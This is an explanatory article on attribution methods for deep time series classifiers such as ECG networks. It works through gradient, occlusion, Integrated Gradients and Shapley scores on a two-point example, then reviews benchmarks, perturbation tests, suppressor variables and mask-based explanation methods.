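# Limits of attribution methods for deep time series classifiers, and the case for looking inside the network

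## Time series classifiers and attribution maps

A time series classifier is a model that assigns one class to a sequence of measurements, such as a heart recording, a spoken vowel or the vibration of a pump. Many of these classifiers are deep neural networks, which compute their output through many layers of arithmetic, using parameters learned from labelled examples. A network can have thousands or millions of parameters, and these don't by themselves explain its decisions. To explain them, researchers mostly use attribution methods, which score how much each measurement in the input contributed to the output. Some researchers now hold that these scores are an incomplete explanation, and that a better one requires experiments on the network's internal parts. Much of the dispute depends on what an attribution score means, and for a small enough example the scores can be calculated by hand.

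An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a time series of the heart's electrical activity, recorded as voltages through electrodes on the skin. A ten-second recording with 500 measurements a second has 5,000 time points. If it uses twelve leads, each of which measures the heart's activity from a different angle, it has twelve channels and forms a grid of 12 by 5,000, or 60,000 numbers. A classifier assigns the whole grid to one of a short list of classes, such as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation or some other disturbance. In *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*, Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues (2026) call a series with one channel univariate and a series with several multivariate. They also stress that, unlike in an ordinary table of data, neighbouring values in a series depend on one another, so their order carries information. Shuffling the ECG's 5,000 time points would keep every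 voltage but destroy the pattern of the heartbeat.

### Convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks

A deep network computes its answer in layers. Each layer is a function with adjustable parameters that takes the output of the layer before it and hands its own output to the next. Foumani, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning for Time Series Classification and Extrinsic Regression*, accordingly describe the whole network as one nested function, with the raw series innermost. The numbers that a layer, or any smaller part of the network, produces for a given input are its activations, and a single element that produces one such number is a unit. The last layer yields one score per class. A function named softmax then converts the scores $S_1, \dots, S_C$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

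$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Training adjusts the parameters until the right class tends to get the highest probability, but nobody chooses what each unit computes.

Convolutional networks slide short filters along the series. Each filter is a list of weights. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the measurements beneath them and adds up the products. This sum, the filter's activation, is large where the series resembles the filter's shape. In an ECG network, one filter might respond to the steep upstroke in the middle of each heartbeat. The Fully Convolutional Network that Foumani and colleagues describe has three such layers, with 128, 256 and 128 filters of lengths 8, 5 and 3. Each layer is followed by a normalisation step and then a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Finally, the network averages each filter's activations over the whole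 series and classifies the series from these averages, which reflect how strongly each pattern occurred but not when.

ResNet, a deeper relative, has nine convolutional layers in three blocks, with a residual connection around each block. A block that receives $h$ and computes $g(h)$ outputs $h + g(h)$. The connection makes deep networks easier to train because it keeps the training signal from fading as it passes back through many layers. It also makes each block add $g(h)$ to a running sum instead of replacing $h$.

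A recurrent network processes the series one time point at a time, updating a state that summarizes what came before. At time $t$ it computes a new state $h_t$ from the old state $h_{t-1}$ and the new measurements $x_t$, and a classifier can use the final state. Simple versions lose information about events far back in the sequence. The two common variants, LSTM (long short-term memory) and GRU (gated recurrent unit), use learned gates to control how much of the old state is kept at each step. *Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes both as designed to capture long-range dependencies.

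Transformers do not read the series step by step. They represent each time point as a vector and use attention heads to move information between time points. For each time point, a head computes weights over all the time points in the series, then takes the weighted sum of vectors derived from them. A single head can therefore combine a measurement at the start of a recording with one at the end in one operation. Between rounds of attention, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which is a small network of two fully connected layers, transforms the vector at each time point separately. Residual connections run around the heads and the MLP blocks.

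Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification*, trained a small transformer to identify which of nine speakers had pronounced a Japanese vowel. Each input has 25 time points and 12 channels, or 300 numbers. Three convolutional layers turn the 12 measurements at each time point into a longer vector. The network adds a learned vector that marks the position in the sequence, because attention alone does not take order into account. Three transformer layers follow, each with eight attention heads. The network then takes the maximum of each vector coordinate over time and passes the results to a final layer with softmax.

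Transformers are the most common choice in recent work. Middlehurst and colleagues counted 54 new multivariate classifiers published in 2025, of which 16 were transformers, seven were convolutional, one was recurrent and 12 were classed as pretrained or general-purpose models. These counts are rough because the survey gave every paper a single label, even hybrids, and left out preprints. *A Simple State Space Model Excels at Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2026) also covers state-space models such as Mamba, which, like recurrent networks, carry a state along a sequence. *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning* (2026) still counts HIVE-COTE 2.0, a large ensemble of mostly non-neural methods, among the leading classifiers.

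### Four ways to score an input

An attribution map has the same shape as the input. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) writes it as a grid of relevance scores $R_{i,t}$, one for each channel $i$ and time $t$, all computed for one chosen class. The ECG has 60,000 scores, which software usually displays as colours over the trace. In methods that keep the sign, a positive score means that the measurement pushed the output towards the class, and a negative score means that it pushed the output away.

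The output being explained must be a single number, $f(x)$, and the choice of number matters. The probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall, so *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the class score before softmax, as do many later methods.

Four methods will serve here, and a series of two measurements is enough to compare them. Let there be one channel and two time points, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let the score for the class "change" be

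$$f(x_1, x_2) = |x_2 - x_1|$$

The score is large when the two measurements differ, whichever is larger. The input to explain is (1, 3), which has a score of 2. Three of the methods also need a baseline, a reference value that stands for "this input is absent". In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify using a baseline by pointing to how people assign blame. When people call something a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Here the baseline is (0, 0), which has a score of 0.

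The gradient is the oldest and cheapest of the four. It is the slope of the score with respect to each input, at the input itself:

$$R_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan and colleagues arrived at the gradient map by starting from linear models, where the weight on a pixel measures how much that pixel counts. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one input, and the gradient is that function's vector of weights. The map shows which inputs need the smallest change to move the score the most. At (1, 3) the second measurement is larger, so the score near this input is $x_2 - x_1$. A small increase in $x_1$ lowers the score at a rate of 1, and a small increase in $x_2$ raises it at the same rate, so the map is (−1, 1).

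Gradients can miss an important input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, when a classifier is already certain, strong evidence can get an attribution score of zero because changing it slightly would not change the output.

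Occlusion replaces one input with its baseline value and records the drop:

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } x'_i)$$

The procedure goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), where the researchers slid a grey square across photographs and watched the probability of the correct label. When the square hid a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply. Ismail and colleagues note that on a time series, one can cover a single cell of the grid or a stretch of neighbouring time points. Each input's attribution is the amount the score drops when that input alone is removed. Setting $x_1$ to 0 gives $|3 - 0| = 3$, so the score rises from 2 to 3 and $x_1$ gets 2 − 3 = −1. Setting $x_2$ to 0 gives $|0 - 1| = 1$, so $x_2$ gets 2 − 1 = 1. The map is again (−1, 1).

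Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, moves gradually from the baseline to the input along a straight line and accumulates the slopes on the way:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients divides the total change in score among the inputs when all of them grow together, in proportion. The points on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3) have the form $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$. At every point except the first, $x_2$ is larger than $x_1$, so the slopes stay at −1 and 1. Multiplying them by the distances travelled, 1 and 3, gives (−1, 3). These attributions add up to 2, the difference between the score of the input and the score of the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and prove that the method always has it, provided the function is smooth almost everywhere.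 On a real network, software approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide the proceeds of a joint venture among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made them a standard tool for explaining models under the name SHAP. Let $v(S)$ be the score when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present, and let $n$ be the number of inputs. Then

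$$R_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs. The formula looks worse than it is. Take the inputs in some order, switch them one at a time from absent to present, note how much each one changes the score as it arrives, and average over all possible orders. The question is what an input adds on average if nobody knows which of the others are already there.

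Two inputs can arrive in two orders. If $x_1$ arrives first, the series goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 3) and the score goes from 0 to 1 to 2, so each input adds 1. If $x_2$ arrives first, the series goes from (0, 0) to (0, 3) to (1, 3) and the score goes from 0 to 3 to 2, so $x_2$ adds 3 and $x_1$ adds −1. Averaging each input's contributions over the two orders gives the map (0, 2), which also adds up to the full change of 2.

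The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For the 300 inputs of the Japanese vowel classifier, occlusion needs 301 runs of the network, while the Shapley formula involves $2^{300}$ subsets. In practice, programs average over a random sample of input orderings.

### Why correct methods disagree

The four maps differ even though the arithmetic in each is correct. Three methods assign −1 to $x_1$, while Shapley values assign it 0. For $x_2$, the four values are 1, 1, 3 and 2. Small changes to the example show where the differences come from.

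| Method | Input (1, 3), baseline (0, 0) | Input (2, 3), baseline (0, 0) | Input (1, 3), baseline (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Occlusion | (−1, 1) | (−2, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (−1, 3) | (−2, 3) | (1, 1) |
| Shapley values | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

Gradient and occlusion agree at (1, 3) only by chance. At (2, 3) the score is 1, and removing $x_2$ by setting it to 0 raises the score to 2, because a drop from 2 to 0 is a bigger change than a rise from 2 to 3. Occlusion therefore gives $x_2$ a negative attribution, while the gradient still gives it a positive one. On a curved or kinked function, changing an input slightly and removing it can have opposite effects.

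Integrated Gradients and Shapley values disagree for a different reason: they use different paths from the baseline to the input. Integrated Gradients uses a straight line, along which $x_2$ is always larger than $x_1$, so increasing $x_1$ only narrows the gap. The Shapley calculation also passes through (1, 0), where $x_1$ alone creates the gap. The +1 that $x_1$ receives there cancels the −1 it receives when $x_2$ is added first. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes these paths using a cube with the baseline at one corner and the input at the opposite corner, where Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal through the cube and Shapley values average over the paths along its edges.

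The function uses $x_1$, but with the baseline at zero, the Shapley calculation gives $x_1$ a score of exactly 0 for every pair of positive measurements in which $x_1$ is the smaller. The score is 0 because the effects of $x_1$ cancel on average, but a reader of a heat map can easily misread it as meaning that $x_1$ has no effect.

Sundararajan and colleagues noticed the same difference between the methods for a closely related function, $\min(x_1, x_2)$. With the same input and baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0) and Shapley values give (½, ½). Both methods are linear in the function, and $|x_2 - x_1|$ equals $x_1 + x_2 - 2\min(x_1, x_2)$, so subtracting twice those scores from (1, 3), the scores for $x_1 + x_2$, recovers (−1, 3) and (0, 2). They remark that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective.

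Mathematical proof also fails to settle the choice between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values computed against a baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi show that each is the only method to satisfy a certain list of requirements, and that the lists differ in one item. The list for Integrated Gradients includes proportionality, which requires attributions to be proportional to the inputs when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. The list for Shapley values instead includes monotonicity, under which raising an input must not lower its attribution if raising it can never lower the output. For the cube of $x_1 + x_2$ at the input (5, 1), with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients splits the total of 216 into 180 and 36, proportional to the inputs, while Shapley values split it into 170 and 46. The gap is modest here, and many practical disagreements will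 be too, but no experiment on the function could show which split is correct.

The last column of the table shows the effect of changing the baseline. When the baseline is (2, 2), the average of the two measurements, all three methods that use a baseline return (1, 1). Measurement $x_1$ now accounts for half of the change, whereas with a baseline of zero it counted against the change or contributed nothing. This is reasonable because a series that starts at 1 and ends at 3 differs equally at both ends from a flat line at 2, but differs mostly at the end from a flat line at 0. A black image is a common baseline for photographs. The obvious candidate for an ECG is zero voltage throughout, but a cardiologist would read that flat trace as a stopped heart or a loose electrode, not as missing information.

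One can also define absence without a fixed baseline, as SHAP originally does, by taking the expected score over the data given the inputs that are present. But neighbouring time points are nearly always correlated, so one measurement carries information about the next, and this method can shift credit from inputs the model uses to inputs it ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi showed this on a linear model of diabetes progression with ten input variables. The fitted model did not use seven of them, yet the conditional version of Shapley values gave all seven non-zero scores. Such scores may satisfy someone who wants to know which measurements carry information about the prediction, but they will mislead someone checking whether the model uses a particular lead.

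Sarpong and Commey (2026) generalise this point in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They argue that every such method depends on choices about what absence means, what to compare with, which path to follow, how to perturb the input, or how to pass credit back through the layers. In their view, the question of which method is correct is usually ill-posed until someone states those choices, so researchers should report them along with the map. A defender of attribution can accept this and reply that gradients, occlusion and the other methods measure different quantities, so disagreement between them is no cause for alarm. But a user who sees a red patch over the third heartbeat rarely knows which quantity it represents.

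### One complaint, three claims

Kalnāre and colleagues raise an objection to attribution methods that would hold even if everyone agreed on a single method. They write that these methods "stop at the model boundary", meaning that they relate the network's inputs to its outputs but leave the causal steps in between unexamined. They propose intervening on layers, attention heads and smaller parts, for instance by copying activations from one run of the network into another. This objection is now a common motivation for work on the interior of time series networks, and it tends to appear alongside two others that require different evidence.

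One criticism of attribution maps is that the scores are wrong. Ismail and colleagues tested attribution methods on artificial series in which they had planted the informative measurements, and reported that most combinations of network and method did not reliably identify them. Each formula correctly computes the quantity it defines, so calling its scores wrong requires a standard from outside the formula. The usual standard is faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, rather than how plausible it seems to a person. Researchers can study faithfulness by experiment, and a failure is not by itself a reason to look inside the network. Ismail and colleagues responded to the failures they found by rescaling the scores, which changes the attribution method without examining the network's internals.

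Another limitation is that even correct scores cannot express the pattern a network responds to. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* that a map of hospital data shows which individual measurements mattered to a prediction but leaves out the clinical concept, spread over hours and several variables, that the model may have recognised in them. The two-point series has the same problem. At (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives (−1, 3) for both $|x_2 - x_1|$ and $x_2 - x_1$. The first function detects any change, while the second detects only a rise and turns negative when the series falls. A reader could not tell from this map which function produced it, though a second map, for a falling series, would distinguish them.

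Kalnāre and colleagues' actual claim is that the scores do not describe mechanism, meaning the components that produce an output, what each of them computes and how they pass results to one another. This claim would hold however much the scores improved. Even an explanation that stated the function $|x_2 - x_1|$ in full, for all inputs, would not show how the network computes it. Different sets of components can compute the same function, and Integrated Gradients is designed to give the same scores whichever set the network uses. Whether this is a defect depends on what someone wants from the explanation. A faithful map would show a cardiologist whether a diagnosis rested on the heartbeat or on a burst of noise from a loose electrode, since that is a question about inputs, but it would not show an engineer which part of the network to repair.

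## When attribution maps point to the wrong inputs

An attribution map is wrong when it highlights inputs that did not matter to the network or misses inputs that did. Detecting such an error requires knowing which inputs mattered, which nobody knows for a real ECG. The 2020 benchmark by Ismail and colleagues avoids this problem by planting informative measurements in known positions. Later studies reused its masking procedure and code, and it is still useful for seeing what kind of mistake the maps make.

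### Right time, wrong channel

Each series in the benchmark has 50 channels and 50 time points, so a map has 2,500 cells. The researchers filled the grid with noise, picked a set of cells, and added 1 to them in one class and subtracted 1 in the other. Depending on the layout, these cells formed a box in the middle of the grid, a box that moved from one series to the next, or a much smaller box. In the sparsest layouts, fewer than 5% of the cells were informative. In two others, the class depended on the position of the altered cells instead of their values. The researchers combined ten such layouts with seven kinds of background noise to make 70 datasets.

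They trained four kinds of network: an LSTM, an LSTM with attention, a transformer, and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), a convolutional network designed for long sequences. They applied ten attribution methods to each, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and sampled Shapley values, with random scores as a control. They reported results only for networks with an accuracy above 95%, so a bad map could not be due to a network that had never learned the task.

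The measures of quality were precision and recall, weighted by the attribution score $R$ because a few cells usually hold most of the total. If $H$ is the set of highlighted cells and $I$ the set of informative cells, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{H \cap I} R}{\sum_{H} R}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{H \cap I} R}{\sum_{I} R}$$

A map with high precision puts little of its score on noise, and one with high recall misses little of the planted signal.

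Most maps highlighted the informative time points but did not distinguish between channels. If one channel got a high score at a time point, nearly every other channel did too. Recall across channels was therefore very high and precision very low. On a twelve-lead ECG, the equivalent map would mark the right heartbeat on all twelve leads, even if the network had relied on only one lead.

The choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of attribution method. For the LSTM, masking the highest-scored cells lowered accuracy about as much as masking random ones. The maps picked out the informative cells for an ordinary convolutional network that treated the grid as an image, and for a TCN once the researchers rearranged the grid into a single long channel. With two or more channels, the TCN's maps became hard to interpret again. Ismail and colleagues think the maps fail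 because time and channels are conflated, but they say the exact mathematical mechanism is still unknown. The same formulas gave good maps for one network and poor maps for another, so the benchmark is not evidence against the formulas in general.

### Temporal Saliency Rescaling

The repair that Ismail and colleagues proposed, Temporal Saliency Rescaling, builds on the half of the job that the maps already did well. It works on top of any attribution method. First, compute the ordinary map. Then set all channels at time $t$ to zero, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes over the whole grid. The total, $\Delta^{\text{time}}_t$, measures how much that time point matters. Repeat this for every time point, and drop those whose total falls below a threshold. For the time points that remain, set one channel $i$ to zero, compute the map once more, and add up the changes to get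 $\Delta^{\text{feature}}_i$. The final score is the product:

$$R^{\text{TSR}}_{i,t} = \Delta^{\text{feature}}_i \times \Delta^{\text{time}}_t$$

The description is ambiguous because channel $i$ is set to zero only at time $t$ in the text, but for the whole series in the formula beside it. If the formula is correct, a channel gets the same factor at every time point that passes the threshold, so the map always highlights the same channels at every highlighted time. This suits a benchmark whose informative regions are boxes. It would suit an ECG less well if the network used one lead at the start of the heartbeat and another at the end, because the map would mark both leads at both times.

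The gains were moderate. For gradient maps of a TCN, rescaling raised the area under the precision curve from 0.328 to 0.381 when the box stayed in the middle, and from 0.229 to 0.326 when it moved. Recall rose from 0.457 to 0.471 with the fixed box and from 0.394 to 0.456 with the moving one. Rescaling did not improve SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a new map for every time point and another for every channel at each time point it keeps. If it kept every time point, a ten-second ECG with twelve leads and 5,000 time points would need 65,000 maps. A variant that scores times and channels independently would need 5,012.

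In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021), three of the same researchers, Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, later tried changing the network instead of the scores. During training, their method substitutes random values for the inputs with the smallest gradients and penalizes differences between the network's outputs for the altered and original series. The penalty stays low only if the network becomes insensitive to inputs it does not need.

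On the 2020 benchmark, the results depended on the architecture. With ordinary training, Integrated Gradients on a TCN beat random scores by 0.233 in precision, averaged over ten datasets, and guided training widened the margin to 0.291. On a transformer, the margin shrank from 0.061 to 0.044. On an LSTM, precision stayed below that of random scores with either kind of training. Guided training also doesn't explain a network that is already in use, because it produces a different network with clearer gradients.

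### Testing maps on real data

An attribution map could be correct even if it highlights a different part of an ECG from the one a cardiologist would use for a diagnosis, because the network may have learned something else, such as a kind of interference common at one hospital. Researchers therefore mostly rely on perturbation tests, which alter the highest-scored inputs and measure how far the output changes.

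Altering inputs produces series unlike any in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. In their 2021 paper, Ismail and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to demonstrate the problem. The images have a black background, so painting a pixel black removes information without making the image strange. They compared this with replacing pixels with the average value, both with and without retraining the network on the altered images. Neither of these common procedures gave the same drop in accuracy as black pixels. They argue that such tests may be unreliable unless one knows what uninformative data look like. For an ECG, that is as unclear as the choice of baseline. The 2020 benchmark had already provided evidence of a problem, since the methods whose top-scored cells caused the steepest loss of accuracy usually had the lowest precision and recall.

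The degradation score is a more careful version of the test. It compares two runs: one removes inputs from the highest-scored down, the other from the lowest-scored up. If $q^{\text{high}}_i$ and $q^{\text{low}}_i$ are the probabilities of the class after $i$ removals in each order, and there are $m$ steps, then

$$DS = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left( q^{\text{low}}_i - q^{\text{high}}_i \right)$$

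Suppose removing the top three points one after another leaves the network with probabilities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, while removing the bottom three leaves it with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The differences are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and the score is their average, 0.43. A score of zero means the order made no difference, and a negative score means the supposedly unimportant points mattered more. Since both runs disturb the series, subtracting one from the other cancels part of the damage caused by the disturbance itself.

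Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, computed degradation scores on four real datasets, using five attribution methods and two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP scored best on average, while the plain gradient often scored near zero or below. These averages hid differences between classes. On FordB, a two-class dataset, InceptionTime's occlusion maps scored close to zero for nearly every series in class 0, whatever values the researchers replaced the points with. Scores for class 1 varied widely and were often high.

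To reveal such differences between classes, Baer and colleagues subtract half the gap between the two class averages from the overall average score. When the classes contain equally many series, the result is the average for the worse class. On a second dataset, FordA, this adjusted score for Integrated Gradients was at most 0.003 for both networks and all six main replacement strategies. So for one of the two classes, the map's ranking was no better than its reverse at identifying which inputs would disturb the prediction if replaced.

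They suspect that the classifier is biased. If the network treats a flat stretch of zeros as evidence for class 0, then zeroing the important points of a class 0 series can only confirm the prediction, so even a perfect map would get a bad score.

### When two tests disagree

Baer, Grau and colleagues could not tell from real data whether the maps were worse for one class or the test was just less reliable for that class. In a second study, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (June 2025), they therefore used synthetic data in which they knew which inputs mattered, as Ismail and colleagues had done, and applied both kinds of test to the same maps.

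Each series had one channel and 150 time points of noise, with a single pattern added at a random position. The pattern was a level shift (a stretch where every value is higher by a constant), a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. In four datasets it was twice as high in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it was twice as long (60 time points instead of 30). The researchers trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on each of the eight datasets and explained the networks with the gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. Most of the networks classified more than 90% of the test series correctly.

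They scored every map in two ways. The first was a precision-recall score against the true position of the pattern, adjusted so that random attributions get 0 and a perfect map gets 1. The second was the degradation score, with inputs replaced by either zeros or noise. A map that finds the pattern should do well on both.

The maps matched the true positions better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score was better for class 0 in six of the eight. For example, the occlusion maps for the ResNet on sine waves of different heights scored 0.681 against the true positions in class 1 and 0.308 in class 0. Their degradation scores, with zeros as replacement, were 0.231 in class 1 and 0.561 in class 0. Across datasets and classes, the average correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.291. Someone with real data has only the degradation score and could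 easily pick the wrong map.

Baer and colleagues point out that one measure captures what the network is sensitive to and the other captures where the distinguishing pattern lies, and that researchers have used the first as a stand-in for the second. They do not conclude that one measure is right and the other wrong. Their study is small, with simple patterns, two networks and three general-purpose methods, but disagreement in such easy conditions gives little reassurance about harder ones.

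The level-shift results show that even the known location of a planted feature can be the wrong standard for judging attribution maps. The maps scored poorly on both measures, and when the shift was longer in class 1, the maps for that class did about as well as random scores. Baer and colleagues think the attributions probably concentrate on the change points, where the level jumps up and drops back, instead of covering the whole raised stretch. A network could sensibly rely on those points, since the distance between them gives the length of the shift and therefore the class. A map that marked only the change points would be faithful to such a network but would miss nearly all the cells that count as correct.

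The researchers standardised the series, rescaling the values to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they did this separately for each series, a longer shift would push the background further down, and a network could also tell the classes apart from the background alone, which the answer key treats as irrelevant. For example, a shift of height 2 leaves the background at about −0.31 on average if it lasts 30 of 150 time points, and at about −0.57 if it lasts 60.

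### Other checks

In *Evaluation of Post-hoc Interpretability Methods in Time-Series Classification* (2023), Turbé and colleagues tried to reduce the side effects of perturbation. According to Baer and colleagues, Turbé's team included perturbed series in the network's training so that altered inputs would no longer be unfamiliar to it. This removes one reason to distrust the test, but the test then applies to a network trained this way, and a network trained without perturbed series may use different inputs.

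An older check works without knowing which inputs a map should mark. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's parameters, or the labels it learned from, with random ones and measured how much the maps changed. Randomising the parameters destroys whatever the network has learned, so a map that barely changes cannot reflect that learning. Passing the check does not show that a method is accurate, because its maps may change completely with the parameters and still mark the wrong channels both before and after.

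Another test of an attribution map is whether it stays the same when it should. In *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) placed short windows from five real datasets in a larger four-channel frame of random noise. Each window filled 15% of the frame and sat near the beginning, in the middle or near the end. Because moving a window didn't change its content, they expected the saliency ranking of its time points to stay the same. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

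For Integrated Gradients, τ was between 0.03 and 0.32 on the TCN and the transformer. On the LSTM it was between 0.77 and 0.95, but only because the scores were concentrated on the last time points regardless of where the window was, so the maps were highly consistent without explaining the LSTM's predictions.

The results seem less negative for the transformer when the attribution method replaces inputs with a baseline. This method placed most of its highest scores inside the real window, with recall between 0.71 and 0.96. Within the window, however, its rankings were almost unrelated to one another, with τ between −0.11 and 0.09. Such a map could show roughly which part of the input the network used, but not which points within it mattered most.

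Balestra and colleagues also moved the window from one channel to another, which should move the highlighted region with it. Agreement was again low for the TCN and the transformer, though in most cases higher than in the first experiment. This result is harder to interpret because the researchers trained separate networks on the original and rearranged data. Two networks trained on the same task can rely on different time points, and a faithful method would then give different maps.

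### Inputs that help without carrying the class

Some inputs improve a network's predictions although they contain no information about the class. Statisticians call them suppressor variables. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse them with an example that goes back to Haufe and colleagues (2014). Let the class be $z$, which is either 1 or −1. One sensor records the class signal mixed with interference $\eta$, and another records the interference alone:

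$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

A classifier that used only the second sensor, $x_2$, would do no better than chance. Yet $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ recovers the class perfectly, because the subtraction removes the interference. Engineers use a reference sensor to cancel hum in the same way.

For a series with $z = 1$ and $\eta = 2$, the input is (3, 2) and the output is 1. With a baseline of zero, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give (3, −2), and the gradient gives (1, −1). All four methods assign a substantial score to $x_2$, a sensor that has no relation to the class. Wilming and colleagues prove, for a more general version of this example, that the gradient, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and several other popular methods do this whenever the noise in the two inputs is correlated. A perturbation test will not catch the error. Removing $x_2$ lets the interference back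 in and makes the classifier worse, so $x_2$ appears important in the test too.

Whether the map is wrong depends on what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) separates two meanings. An input can be important because it influences the model's decision, or because it is statistically related to the target. The score of −2 is correct in the first sense, since the model does use the second sensor, but wrong in the second sense.

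Wilming and colleagues prefer the second standard because, they argue, people who are told that an input is important usually assume it is related to the outcome. Some methods do give the suppressor a score of zero, including one by Haufe and colleagues that scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. These methods succeed because they use the correlations in the training data, while the others use only the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) also warns that an explanation may suggest changing a suppressor to change the outcome, although this would have no effect in the real world. But a score of zero would mislead an engineer who wants to know whether the classifier will break when the reference sensor fails.

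Time series contain many potential suppressors because neighbouring measurements share noise. Some of Ismail and colleagues' datasets include them by construction. In the autoregressive datasets, each noise value is 0.9 times the previous one plus a new random amount with a standard deviation of 1. At the first informative time point, a signal of ±1 is added to noise with a standard deviation of about 2.3. Subtracting 0.9 times the previous measurement preserves the signal and reduces the noise's standard deviation to 1. A good classifier should therefore use that previous measurement, even though it is labelled uninformative in the answer key. An attribution map that correctly highlighted it would lose precision.

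This defence covers only part of the failure, however. The channels in that benchmark are independent, so the noise in one channel cannot help to remove noise from another. An optimal classifier would therefore ignore the uninformative channels at an informative time point, which are the cells the maps wrongly marked. A trained network is not optimal and may respond to them slightly, but that would hardly justify scoring them like the planted signal.

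### Learned masks and newer methods

Defenders of attribution can fairly object that most of this evidence concerns general-purpose methods, many of which researchers developed for images or tables. Methods designed for time series often take a different approach. They treat the map as an unknown and search for it. In outline, such a method gives every cell a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1 and blends the series $x$ with a replacement $r$, so that a cell with $m = 1$ keeps its measurement and a cell with $m = 0$ loses it. It then adjusts the mask to make the following quantity as small as possible:

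$$D\big(f(x),\; f(m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot r)\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,t} m_{i,t}$$

Here $\odot$ is cell-by-cell multiplication, $D$ measures how much the output has changed, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping a cell. The result is a small set of measurements that is enough to preserve the prediction.

This addresses the mistake of marking every channel at a time point. Keeping an unnecessary channel raises the second term without lowering the first, so the search tends to discard it. The method also judges cells together, whereas occlusion removes them one at a time and can overlook two measurements when either can substitute for the other. The drawback is lower recall. If ten channels carry the same information, the optimal mask keeps one or two, and the others look irrelevant although the network uses them all.

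*Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) describes masking methods as the dominant approach to explaining time series models. Dynamask (2021) learns a mask over time and penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring time points. ExtrMask also learns the values that replace masked inputs, so the baseline need not be chosen by hand. ContraLSP further constrains those values. The 2026 paper's own method moves the mask partly into the frequency domain.

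Masked series differ from the data the network was trained on, so TimeX trains a surrogate, a second model that can handle masked inputs, and derives the explanation from it. Its successor TimeX++ learns the explanation under an information bottleneck, a training objective that keeps as little of the input as possible while retaining what determines the label. According to *TimeSAE* (2026), TimeX++ produces altered series that keep their label and still resemble the original data. An extension in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) produces counterfactuals, which are altered series that the classifier assigns to a different class. An explanation derived from a surrogate is faithful to the original network only as far as the two models work alike.

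Several newer methods score stretches of the series instead of single points. WinIT removes a whole segment and measures how the prediction changes. ShapeX divides the series into characteristic subsequences and computes a Shapley value for each, so it scores far fewer parts than there are time points.

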